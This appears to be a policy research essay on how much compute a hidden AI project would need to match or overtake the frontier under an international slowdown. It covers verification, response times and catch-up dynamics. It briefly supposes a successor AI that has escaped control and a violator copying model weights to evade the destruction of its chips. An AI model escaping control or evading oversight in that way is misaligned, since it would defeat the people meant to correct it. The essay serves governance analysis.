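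These savings apply to matching a fixed level of capability. A follower that wants to remain six months behind must train a new model each time the leader releases one, and each new model may need a larger training run. The follower also saves little on work the leader hasn't yet done. To overtake the leader, it has to do its own exploratory research, and from then on it should need about as much compute as a leader.

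The savings also depend on continued access to declared developers' models. Ahmed lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the reasons Chinese companies might fall further behind. In Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, China's position likewise depends on its access to chips and its ability to distill American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls, but it is hard to dispute that if declared developers stopped selling access to their best models, a hidden effort would lose a source of training data that today's followers have.

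### The case against using compute share

When methods spread quickly, a developer's share of compute may be a poor predictor of its rank. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, yet China's best models are within months of the frontier. Among American companies, Anthropic used little more than half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and about two thirds as much a year later, but in December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models that Raschka compared. On this view, an inspector would be wrong to dismiss a project because it has only a few percent of the frontier's compute.

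The Anthropic example is weaker than it looks because Anthropic's compute was growing faster than OpenAI's. If both companies' hardware grew in line with their spending during 2026, Anthropic would have ended the year with about 4.8 million H100e and OpenAI with about 5.2 million. Anthropic also never had a small share of compute. Better methods can easily overcome a twofold gap in compute but not a 200-fold one.

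The Chinese companies are stronger evidence, but they have stayed behind. Methods that spread from the leader can help a follower get close to the frontier without helping it pass the leader. The companies' complaints also suggest that they are short of chips. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that bans on advanced chips are the company's problem and that money never has been. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also finds that compute constrains Chinese laboratories, particularly startups. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

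RAND adds that a country can match the quality of a rival's model without matching what the rival can do with it. If AI systems work as virtual employees, the number a country can run, including for AI research, depends on its compute. A hidden effort might therefore have a model as good as anyone's and still improve it slowly. This matters more as AI takes over research, because a small stock of chips then limits both the number of AI researchers and the experiments they can run.

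Compute share is thus a poor guide to which of several similarly sized developers has the best model, but it is more useful for judging which small efforts could remain at the frontier. How useful it is for small efforts depends on how much leaks. If nearly everything leaks within months, a hidden effort needs only enough compute to repeat the leaders' final training runs, which take a small part of the compute the leaders use.

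### How large a share would be enough

For OpenAI, that small part is about 10% of total compute. Final runs took about 10% of its research compute in 2024, and research took about half of its compute in 2025, so final runs used roughly 5% of the total. Doubling this allows for pilot runs and failures. An effort that had to do much of the research itself would need 4 to 10 times the compute used in its final runs, the range at MiniMax and OpenAI. The next table applies these shares to OpenAI's holdings at the end of 2025, when it had 10–15% of the compute in operation worldwide.

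| What leaks | Share of the leading developer's compute | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all methods, quickly | 10% | 170,000 | 1–1.5% |
| Some methods, so the effort must do its own research | 20–50% | 350,000–870,000 | 2–7.5% |

DeepSeek's position fits the first row reasonably well. It had barely 1% of the world's compute and drew heavily on others' work, and it stayed close to the frontier without reaching it. The comparison cannot confirm the estimate, because the two figures are for different dates and DeepSeek's share is a guess.

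Plan A would lower the share of world compute that a hidden effort needs, because it divides the frontier among dozens of companies. If 24 companies split 300 million H100e equally, each would have 12.5 million. A tenth of that is 1.25 million, or about 0.4% of world compute, slightly less than the AI Futures Project's median estimate of what China could divert. If every company then expanded its training runs by 2.6 times a year, a hidden project of 1.5 million H100e would fall below the threshold in about two months. But Plan A also caps capability, which may keep companies from training the largest models their chips allow. The more slowly the cap rises, the longer a project of this size could keep up.

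## Estimating the compute needed for a decisive lead in algorithms

A hidden effort could match the frontier with far less hardware if its methods were efficient enough. It has a decisive lead in algorithms when its gain in efficiency more than offsets its smaller stock of compute and others cannot close the difference in the time they have to respond. In terms of effective compute,

lead = efficiency multiple × (own compute ÷ frontier's compute)

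The efficiency multiple is the compute the frontier's methods need for a given result, divided by the compute the hidden effort's methods need for the same result. A lead of 1 is parity, which an effort with 0.5% of the frontier's compute reaches at a multiple of 1 ÷ 0.005 = 200. At the end of 2025, 0.5% of OpenAI's compute was about 8,700 H100e.

At recent rates, the frontier's effective compute grows about 7.8 times a year. To be a year ahead, an effort with 0.5% of the frontier's compute would need methods about 1,600 times as efficient, which is a factor of 200 to match the frontier multiplied by 7.8 for the year's lead. Even then, it could not run as many copies of its model as others can run of theirs unless inference had also become more efficient. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models progress in inference efficiency separately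 from progress in training efficiency.

The compute in this formula is what a party can use once it has the better methods, which may be much more than it used to find them. China has about 10% of the AI compute deployed since 2022, and the United States has 72%. If China could switch all its declared chips to training, it would need methods about 7 times as efficient to reach parity and about 56 times as efficient to be a year ahead. The United States would need no gain for parity. The target is therefore a 200-fold efficiency gain for an isolated project that can use only its own chips, but nearer 7-fold for a state with a large declared stock.

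Rival AI companies have already differed about tenfold in training efficiency. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours to train, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.84 million and performed about as well or worse. That difference would offset an elevenfold disadvantage in chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, which also leave out the research behind the model. Llama may also be a weak comparison, if other American companies were already training more efficiently. Still, a sevenfold advantage is within the range that one company has achieved over another, while a 200-fold advantage is far outside it.

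### What past discoveries cost

Finding a better method may take only a tiny fraction of the compute that the method saves. Barnett cataloged the 36 pretraining innovations by tracing each method used in five open models (three generations of Llama and two of DeepSeek) back to the paper that introduced it. Barnett then added up the calculations in all the training runs that each paper described and recorded the speed of the hardware.

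Developing the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on hardware less than a tenth as fast as one H100. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the step in which a transformer relates words to one another, took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took almost no FLOP but needed hardware as fast as 50 H100s. A quarter of the innovations, including ZeRO, needed negligible FLOP, often because the new method gave results mathematically identical to the old one's, so researchers only had to check its speed.

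Eight H100s were enough for about half of the innovations. At 40% utilization, they can perform 10^21 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2, in under four days. Barnett infers that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states.

These figures probably understate the compute a research program needs. They cover only published experiments, so they omit failed ideas, early exploration and the earlier work that each innovation built on. They also omit most of the later tests of whether a method still worked in large models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic may have made unpublished discoveries that took more compute, and Barnett did not examine post-training. On the other hand, researchers with plenty of chips had little reason to economize, so a project short of compute might have made the same discoveries with less.

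Discoveries are also requiring more compute. Among innovations that needed more than negligible FLOP, the total FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That much computation is 80 H100e-years. A project with 10,000 H100e could produce 125 such innovations a year if every idea worked, or about 12 if nine in ten failed after using the same amount of compute. At the lower rate, it would take three years to produce as many innovations as Barnett found in all five models.

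### Gains that depend on scale

Innovations differ in value, which a simple count ignores. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which ones produced the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from switching from the older LSTM design to the transformer, gave a factor of 21.7, but together the improvements saved only a factor of 7.9 because they overlap. Including published estimates for methods they could not test, the total was a factor of about 76.

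Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could account for. At 10^16 FLOP, the whole gain might be only about 20-fold.

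If this pattern holds, a small project benefits less from good algorithms than a large one does, and it may fail to recognize them, because a method that greatly improves a large model can make little difference in a small test. But the pattern may not hold, because the extrapolation goes far beyond the largest models in the experiments, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

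A large budget in that study is also small by today's standards. A run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP takes about one H100e-year, so 16 H100e could finish it in less than four weeks. Any hidden effort large enough to worry about could therefore have discovered and used both of the innovations that mattered most. Limited compute would hold it back only if newer methods had to be tested at training scales it could not reach. A project with 10,000 H100e can test an idea at 10^24 FLOP in three days, but at 10^26 FLOP it can run only about one test a year.

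Scale dependence also affects what an efficiency multiple means. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

An innovation that raises b gives the same improvement at every budget, while one that raises k, the slope, gives a larger improvement at larger budgets. A state that found a slope-raising method in small secret tests and then applied it on a large declared stock would have a bigger lead than its tests had indicated. An isolated project, with no such stock to use, would gain less from the same method. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping beyond a point set by the available training compute. No efficiency multiple would then bring an effort with 0.5% of the compute to parity.

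Cunningham and colleagues don't think this is inevitable. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they kept buying more chips and had no reason to look for anything else. A project with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that work with little compute. Nobody has tried this with frontier-level talent, so it is hard to say how much such a search would find.

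### How research effort becomes progress

Economists describe research with a production function, an equation that relates the inputs of research to its output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(compute, labor)^λ

A is the efficiency of current algorithms, and θ is a constant. F combines experiment compute and research labor into one measure of effort. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower if people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

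The growing difficulty of finding new ideas greatly slows a project with fixed resources. A threefold gain every year would compound to a 200-fold gain in under five years, but developers achieved that pace while rapidly expanding their research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year, which implies a "return to research", λ ÷ (1 − φ), of about 1. With that return and λ = 1, a constant effort improves algorithms by the same absolute amount each year instead of by the same factor. Even an effort as large as the frontier's would then need about 180 years to achieve a 200-fold gain.

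That figure depends heavily on the estimate of past progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across all of training improves tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled each year, the return would be about 2.1, and a constant effort on the frontier's scale would improve efficiency 200-fold in about ten years. Its gain over exactly a decade would be about 180-fold, compared with about 12-fold at the lower return. The AI Futures Project's assumption that a small secret project improves its methods 10- to 100-fold in a decade is therefore generous, unless AI researchers make up for the project's small size.

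Duplicated work slows large projects more than small ones. A hidden effort with 0.5% of the leader's labor and experiment compute progresses at 0.5% of the leader's speed when λ is 1, but at 7% when λ is 0.5. A λ of 0.5 fits the dates of the secret project in *AI 2040*.

### Whether labor can replace experiments

A hidden effort might have plenty of AI researchers but few chips for experiments. Its speed then depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. When σ is 0, research needs labor and compute in fixed proportions, so extra labor is useless without extra compute. When σ is 1, as in Greenblatt's model, extra labor always helps but with diminishing effect. When σ is above 1, research can continue with labor alone.

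Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. If total compute is the relevant input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labor good substitutes. But frontier models also grew, so much that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of total compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

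The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not matter much, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both results. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate near zero could be "badly wrong" for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

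Tom Davidson has argued in an online post that compute may not be the limit. As Whitfill and Wu present the argument, labor might substitute for compute because researchers with more time can choose their experiments better, design them more carefully and learn more from small ones. Their model includes a factor for how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a hidden effort's AI researchers could predict a method's value from experiments 200 times smaller than the leader needs, the effort could get as many useful results as the leader with 0.5% of the leader's experiment compute. Skeptics reply that someone must eventually test an idea at full scale, and Gundlach's results suggest that small tests can mislead researchers about the most valuable ideas.

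A worked example shows how much is at stake. Let k and l be the hidden effort's experiment compute and labor, as multiples of what a leading developer had before the agreement. With Greenblatt's weights, research speed relative to that developer is

speed = (0.45 × k^r + 0.55 × l^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes k^0.45 × l^0.55. The next table sets k at 0.005.

| Elasticity of substitution | Same labor as the leader | 10 times the labor | 100 times the labor |
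|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, total compute) | 40% | 380% | 3,800% |
| 1 (Greenblatt's model) | 9% | 33% | 116% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 0 (close to Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

With high substitution, a hidden effort with ten times the labor would progress almost four times as fast as the leader had, despite having hardly any chips for experiments. With low substitution, it would take about 90 years to do what the leader did in one, and adding more AI researchers would not help. The top row is hard to believe at its extreme, because it implies that enough researchers could make rapid progress without experiments. The bottom row seems too pessimistic, since people do learn from small experiments. But substitution values between 0.5 and 1 are all plausible, and with 100 times the labor they give speeds ranging from about 1% of the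 leader's to faster than the leader's.

Abundant AI labor also requires compute. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12% of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026. An isolated project with 0.5% of a leading company's R&D compute in total could run only a small fraction of that company's AI researchers with the same models. If its labor and experiment compute are both 0.5% of the company's, its research speed is also 0.5% of the company's at every elasticity. The example therefore fits an isolated project much less well than a state or company with plenty of permitted compute for running models.

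### How much AI now contributes to AI research

The best evidence on how much labor AI can supply comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Over 11 weeks, METR examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

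METR's central estimate is that the pace of progress doubled, but this estimate is quite uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so progress on open-ended work may have been slower. But METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

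Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning that attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which limits how far they can rely on it. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say which of them rested on redacted material. It also wrote that much of this material had more than one plausible interpretation.

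A doubling in the pace of overall AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labor, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability also depends on training compute, so algorithmic progress must have sped up more than overall progress, perhaps by a factor of two to three. Labor is only one input to algorithmic progress. If it matters about as much as experiment compute, its contribution must have grown by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Keeping up the new pace takes still more labor as the easier ideas run out, and Cotra roughly guesses that the current increase is tenfold.

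Anthropic's employees give a similar figure, about 12-fold, for the help they get from internal models. This does not strongly confirm Cotra's figure, because people judge their own productivity badly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

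Other measurements show that AI is doing more of the work, but not how much faster the work goes. Anthropic describes a test in which models rerun the code behind published papers to try to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test 15 months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, presumably from a very low base. They also cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026.

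Some evidence also suggests that more AI labor doesn't always help. METR spent increasing amounts on AI agents working to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train fastest. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The result comes from a single run of one small task, and newer models may do better, but it suggests that a hundred times as many copies of the same model would do much less than a hundred times as much useful work.

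METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has also reached the level its safety policy calls dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" that level.

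A copy of a late-2026 frontier model may give a hidden effort something like ten times the labor of the staff who use it. Declared developers would have the same advantage unless the agreement forbade them to use it. Under a halt, only the hidden effort would be using AI researchers to advance the frontier.

### When progress feeds on itself

Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then find still better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how strong it is compared with the growing difficulty of new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues call progress self-sustaining if it accelerates with no growth in human labor, compute or other outside inputs. A hidden effort with a fixed stock of chips is in exactly that situation. Their condition, in simplified form, is

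return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's index, and set the return to research at 1 and the last term at 6.5. Progress is then self-sustaining if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the current increase per point, they spread a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The result is about 9%, which is below the threshold, although they think the figure has been rising.

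Both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold increase is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, which would put current progress above it. Anthropic's staff report a 12-fold increase, which would also just pass the 15% threshold if it occurred over the same 16 points. However, they report it for internal models that probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the increase over more points. So it is unclear whether progress is already self-sustaining. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings reaches superintelligence within a year.

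Experiment compute could stop the loop. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion in algorithmic quality with fixed compute requires

- φ + λ > 1 if σ is above 1
- φ + 0.55 × λ > 1 if σ is exactly 1, with Greenblatt's weight for labor
- φ > 1 if σ is below 1.

If research labor is a poor substitute for experiments, the condition for an explosion is very hard to meet. Ideas would have to get easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case human researchers alone could have set off an explosion. So if experiments are essential, a hidden effort with few chips may get a burst of progress but not a lasting acceleration.

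People can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology. It gives more AI research per unit of compute, and it shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks complement one another, adding AI researchers helps less and less while some tasks still need humans. A secret project with a small staff would reach the point of diminishing returns sooner than a large company. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion.

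AI may also improve only some parts of training. Suppose two processes each take half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training would still need 50.5% of the original compute, so its overall efficiency would less than double. To make training 200 times as efficient overall, AI would have to improve every process that takes a significant share of the compute.

If the loop becomes self-sustaining, a small difference in project size can produce a large difference in outcome. Suppose two projects have equally good algorithms, and the larger one initially improves them at a rate of threefold per year. The smaller has 20% less compute and is 20% slower. Assume the rate of improvement is proportional to A^E, where E combines the growing difficulty of finding ideas with the help that better AI gives to research.

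| E | Larger project's gain after 3 years | Smaller project's gain after 3 years | Ratio after 3 years | Ratio after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (progress slows) | 7 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 (steady growth) | 27 | 14 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 (progress accelerates) | 220 | 42 | 5 | 90 |

In the accelerating case, the smaller project reaches a 200-fold gain only nine months after the larger one, but by then the larger project has improved its algorithms almost 5,000-fold. No real process could follow such a curve for long, though it illustrates why a lead that looks modest when measured in months might be decisive. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small gaps in technical skill between companies or countries could become large gaps in capability and power.

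Size may also determine whether a project's progress accelerates. Suppose that φ is 0.5, λ is 1 and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. A project with a leading developer's labor and experiment compute has a combined exponent of 1.05, so its progress accelerates. With 20% less experiment compute, the exponent is 0.99 and progress slows. With such low substitution, this difference would last only until the larger project's AI labor had grown by 22%, when a shortage of experiments would push its exponent below 1 too. Small differences in size matter most if labor can replace experiments, which is also when a hidden effort needs the fewest chips.

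### How much compute a decisive lead would take

Rearranging the formula for research speed gives an estimate of how many chips a hidden effort needs for experiments. The next table assumes a halt, a five-year project, and ten times the research labor of a leading company before the agreement. It also assumes that the company's algorithms improved threefold a year and that its research compute was 870,000 H100e, OpenAI's approximate figure at the end of 2025. A sevenfold gain in five years requires 35% of the company's speed, and a 200-fold gain requires 96%.

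| Elasticity of substitution | Experiment compute for a 7-fold gain | Experiment compute for a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 | 5,000 H100e | 48,000 H100e |
| 0.5 | 140,000 H100e | 400,000 H100e |
| 0 | 310,000 H100e | 840,000 H100e |

These figures exclude the compute needed to run the AI researchers. If that takes 12% of a leading company's research compute, as Anthropic's estimate suggests, it would add about 100,000 H100e. The true amount could be lower, since Anthropic's figure may include experiments. An isolated project would have to supply this compute itself, and with an elasticity of 1 it would need about 150,000 H100e in total for a 200-fold gain. A state that could run its AI researchers on permitted chips might need to hide only its experiments. If it could later switch a tenth of the world's compute to training, a sevenfold gain would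 bring it level with a country holding 72% of the world's compute, and the hidden experiments for that gain might need only 5,000 H100e.

The table does not account for ideas becoming harder to find, which would raise every figure, or for self-reinforcing progress, which would lower them. It also assumes that the other parties make no progress. If declared developers keep improving their own methods, only discoveries they have not made count toward the lead.

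Better data on how well research labor and experiment compute substitute for each other would narrow the range of estimates more than a better count of chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labor and experiment compute research teams get, then compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

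## Comparing the hidden lead with the time others need to respond

A hidden effort's technical lead matters strategically only if its owner can use it before others remove it, which is the comparison behind Nitze's standard of effective verification. The lead is significant when

time to use the lead < time to notice it + time to agree on a response + time to carry out the response

The time needed to use the lead runs from when the hidden effort pulls ahead until its owner has achieved something others cannot reverse, such as disabling a rival's defenses. If others respond by resuming AI development, their response time includes the time they need to catch up. More chips can help a hidden effort exploit its lead faster, but can also help declared developers close that lead faster.

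### How long each response takes

At declared sites, a violation could go unnoticed for anything from minutes to a month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, points out in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that a company audited monthly would have a month to misuse its chips between visits. Plan A would publish logs of data center activity as it happens, so rival companies and governments could raise the alarm at once. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors who work alongside a company's staff, question them and examine the hardware.

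An undeclared site has no logs or resident inspectors, so other governments would depend on intelligence gathering. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the difficulty of observing a rival's AI projects weakens proposals to deter that rival by threatening sabotage.

Agreeing on a response can take longer than noticing a hidden effort. When US agencies disagreed about Soviet underground tests in 1987, the government took three years to drop its accusation. The Iran deal's breakout time of 12 months is probably the closest thing to an official estimate for the whole process, from noticing to responding. Nobody has measured these times for AI, so the following figures are assumptions.

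| Response | Likely time after the decision | Effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of a suspected site | Days to a month if the host cooperates | Confirms the violation but removes nothing |
| Sanctions and trade controls | Months to years | Slow the effort's growth |
| Resumed development | Weeks with working clusters, years without them | Lets others catch up |
| Attack or remote shutdown | Hours to days | Removes chips but not copied weights |

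Sanctions look too slow to remove a lead of a few months. After years of American controls on chip exports, Chinese developers were still less than a year behind the frontier. Kokotajlo sees tariffs and extra controls as responses to activities that worry other governments but don't justify destroying data centers.

For the worst violations, the AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centers somewhere China could seize them, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own within American reach, perhaps in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. Kokotajlo hopes this would make destroying the compute fairly bloodless and less likely to start a world war.

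The arrangement covers new, declared data centers. Other governments would first have to find a secret facility, and might then have to attack it on its owner's home territory, with the risk of war that Plan A is meant to avoid. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, also warns that a violator could copy its weights and methods elsewhere before anyone destroyed its chips.

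### A six-month lead against two kinds of opponent

Suppose that a hidden effort is ahead by as much progress as a leading company made in six months before the agreement. Others take a month to notice and a month to agree that they should resume development. They then restart at a speed v, while the hidden effort continues at a speed u, both measured relative to the leading company's old pace. The time they need to catch up after restarting, in months, is

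(6 + u × delay) ÷ (v − u)

where the delay is the number of months between the start of the lead and the restart. If v is no greater than u, they never catch up.

In the first case, declared developers have kept their large clusters and need four weeks to restart them, which brings the total delay to about three months. If they return to their old pace and the hidden effort advances at a tenth of that pace, declared developers need another seven months to catch up. Under Plan A, they might have far more compute than before. Forethought calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. With that much more compute, declared developers would restart at 25 times their old pace and catch up in about eight days.

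In the second case, the parties have dismantled their clusters. One participant in an online discussion of *AI 2040* suggested destroying much of the GPU stock, the chip factories and their equipment, and dispersing the engineers. If rebuilding takes three years, the total delay is 38 months, though rebuilding may take longer without those engineers.

| Position of the other parties | Lead lasts, if the hidden effort advances at a tenth of the old pace | Lead lasts, if it advances at the old pace |
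|---|---|---|
| Clusters intact, restart at the old pace | 10 months | Indefinitely |
| Clusters intact with 100 times the compute | 3.3 months | 3.4 months |
| Clusters dismantled, old pace after three years | 4 years | Indefinitely |

The right-hand column matters if the hidden effort's own AI does most of its research, because a lead could then let the effort advance much faster than one would expect from its hardware.

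The lead required can depend heavily on other developers' capacity to restart. Suppose the owner needs a year to use its lead and advances at a tenth of the old pace. A lead of about eight months is then enough against developers who restart at their old pace, but the owner would need almost 19 years against developers with 100 times the compute. Any lead would last long enough against parties that have dismantled their clusters, unless they found another response.

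In the dismantled world, attacking the violator is a better response than resuming development, because the violator could not easily replace its chips and copied weights would have few other chips to run on. Under MIRI's draft, the chips would remain in monitored facilities and could be restarted fairly quickly, but a long research ban might scatter the people who know how to use them.

Resuming development also ends the slowdown that the agreement was meant to secure. It may counter a rival's lead, but it does nothing about a dangerous successor AI that has already escaped control. To prevent that, other governments must act before the hidden effort finishes training, so a short restart time does not justify tolerating a larger hidden effort.

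### How much compute it takes to use a lead

A project that has just trained a strong model may be unable to run many copies of it. At 5% utilization, one H100e running a model with 100 billion active parameters produces about 250 tokens a second. If each copy generates 50 tokens a second, one H100e can run five copies. With a model ten times as large, each copy needs two H100e.

| Use | Illustrative number of copies | H100e with the smaller model | H100e with the larger model |
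|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Further AI research, without experiments | 10,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Economic or military production | 16 million | 3.2 million | 32 million |

The numbers of copies are only examples. Ten thousand is comparable to Scher's estimate of how many people matter to frontier development, and 16 million is roughly a tenth of the US workforce. A copy may do more or less than one person's work, and estimates of how many digital workers a company can run differ by a factor of hundreds.

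Cyber operations need few copies of a model because an attacker can reuse one discovery against many targets, and even open-weight models can produce working attacks cheaply. Any project with enough chips to train a frontier model could therefore mount a serious cyber campaign, so the threshold depends almost entirely on the cost of training. It is less clear how much damage the campaign would do, since defenders may have strong models too.

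Further research also needs relatively few copies, but a small project can use its lead to widen it only if research labor can replace most experiments.

A project with 10,000 H100e could run between 5,000 and 50,000 AI copies, far too few for economic and military production. Even the secret project in *AI 2040*, with 500,000 H100e, could run at most 2.5 million. Production also requires factories, materials and energy, and other governments would have time to see the buildup.

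A state could escape this limit by moving its secret model onto its declared chips. It would then need to hide only enough compute to develop the model. The transfer would probably reveal the violation, so the state would need to achieve its aim before others cut off the codes or seized the data centers.

### Whether a lead in capability gives power

Even a short lead could be dangerous if AI speeds up research across many fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. If that century of progress took five years, a six-month lead would equal ten years of progress at the old pace, enough to put one side's weapons a generation ahead. Forethought considers the possibility that a single project using the compute available under Plan A could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive strategic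 advantage.

According to an essay in Lawfare, participants in the US–Chinese race think that the winner may gain unassailable military dominance and that the runner-up risks annihilation. The essay calls the race misguided. Whether or not these beliefs are correct, a government that holds them will treat even a small hidden effort as an emergency.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet, two transformative technologies that they still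 regard as normal.

Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously and want to measure progress toward it. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The tests are weak evidence about the newest models, and a hidden effort might still make plenty of progress on research problems with measurable results, such as reducing the compute needed for training.

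Their argument is most convincing for economic production, where an inventor depends on customers, suppliers and regulators. It also applies to much of military power, because armed forces have to build weapons and learn to use them. It applies less to cyber operations, in which the attacker doesn't need the victim's cooperation, and to AI research inside one organization. A state can also exempt a secret military project from many ordinary rules.

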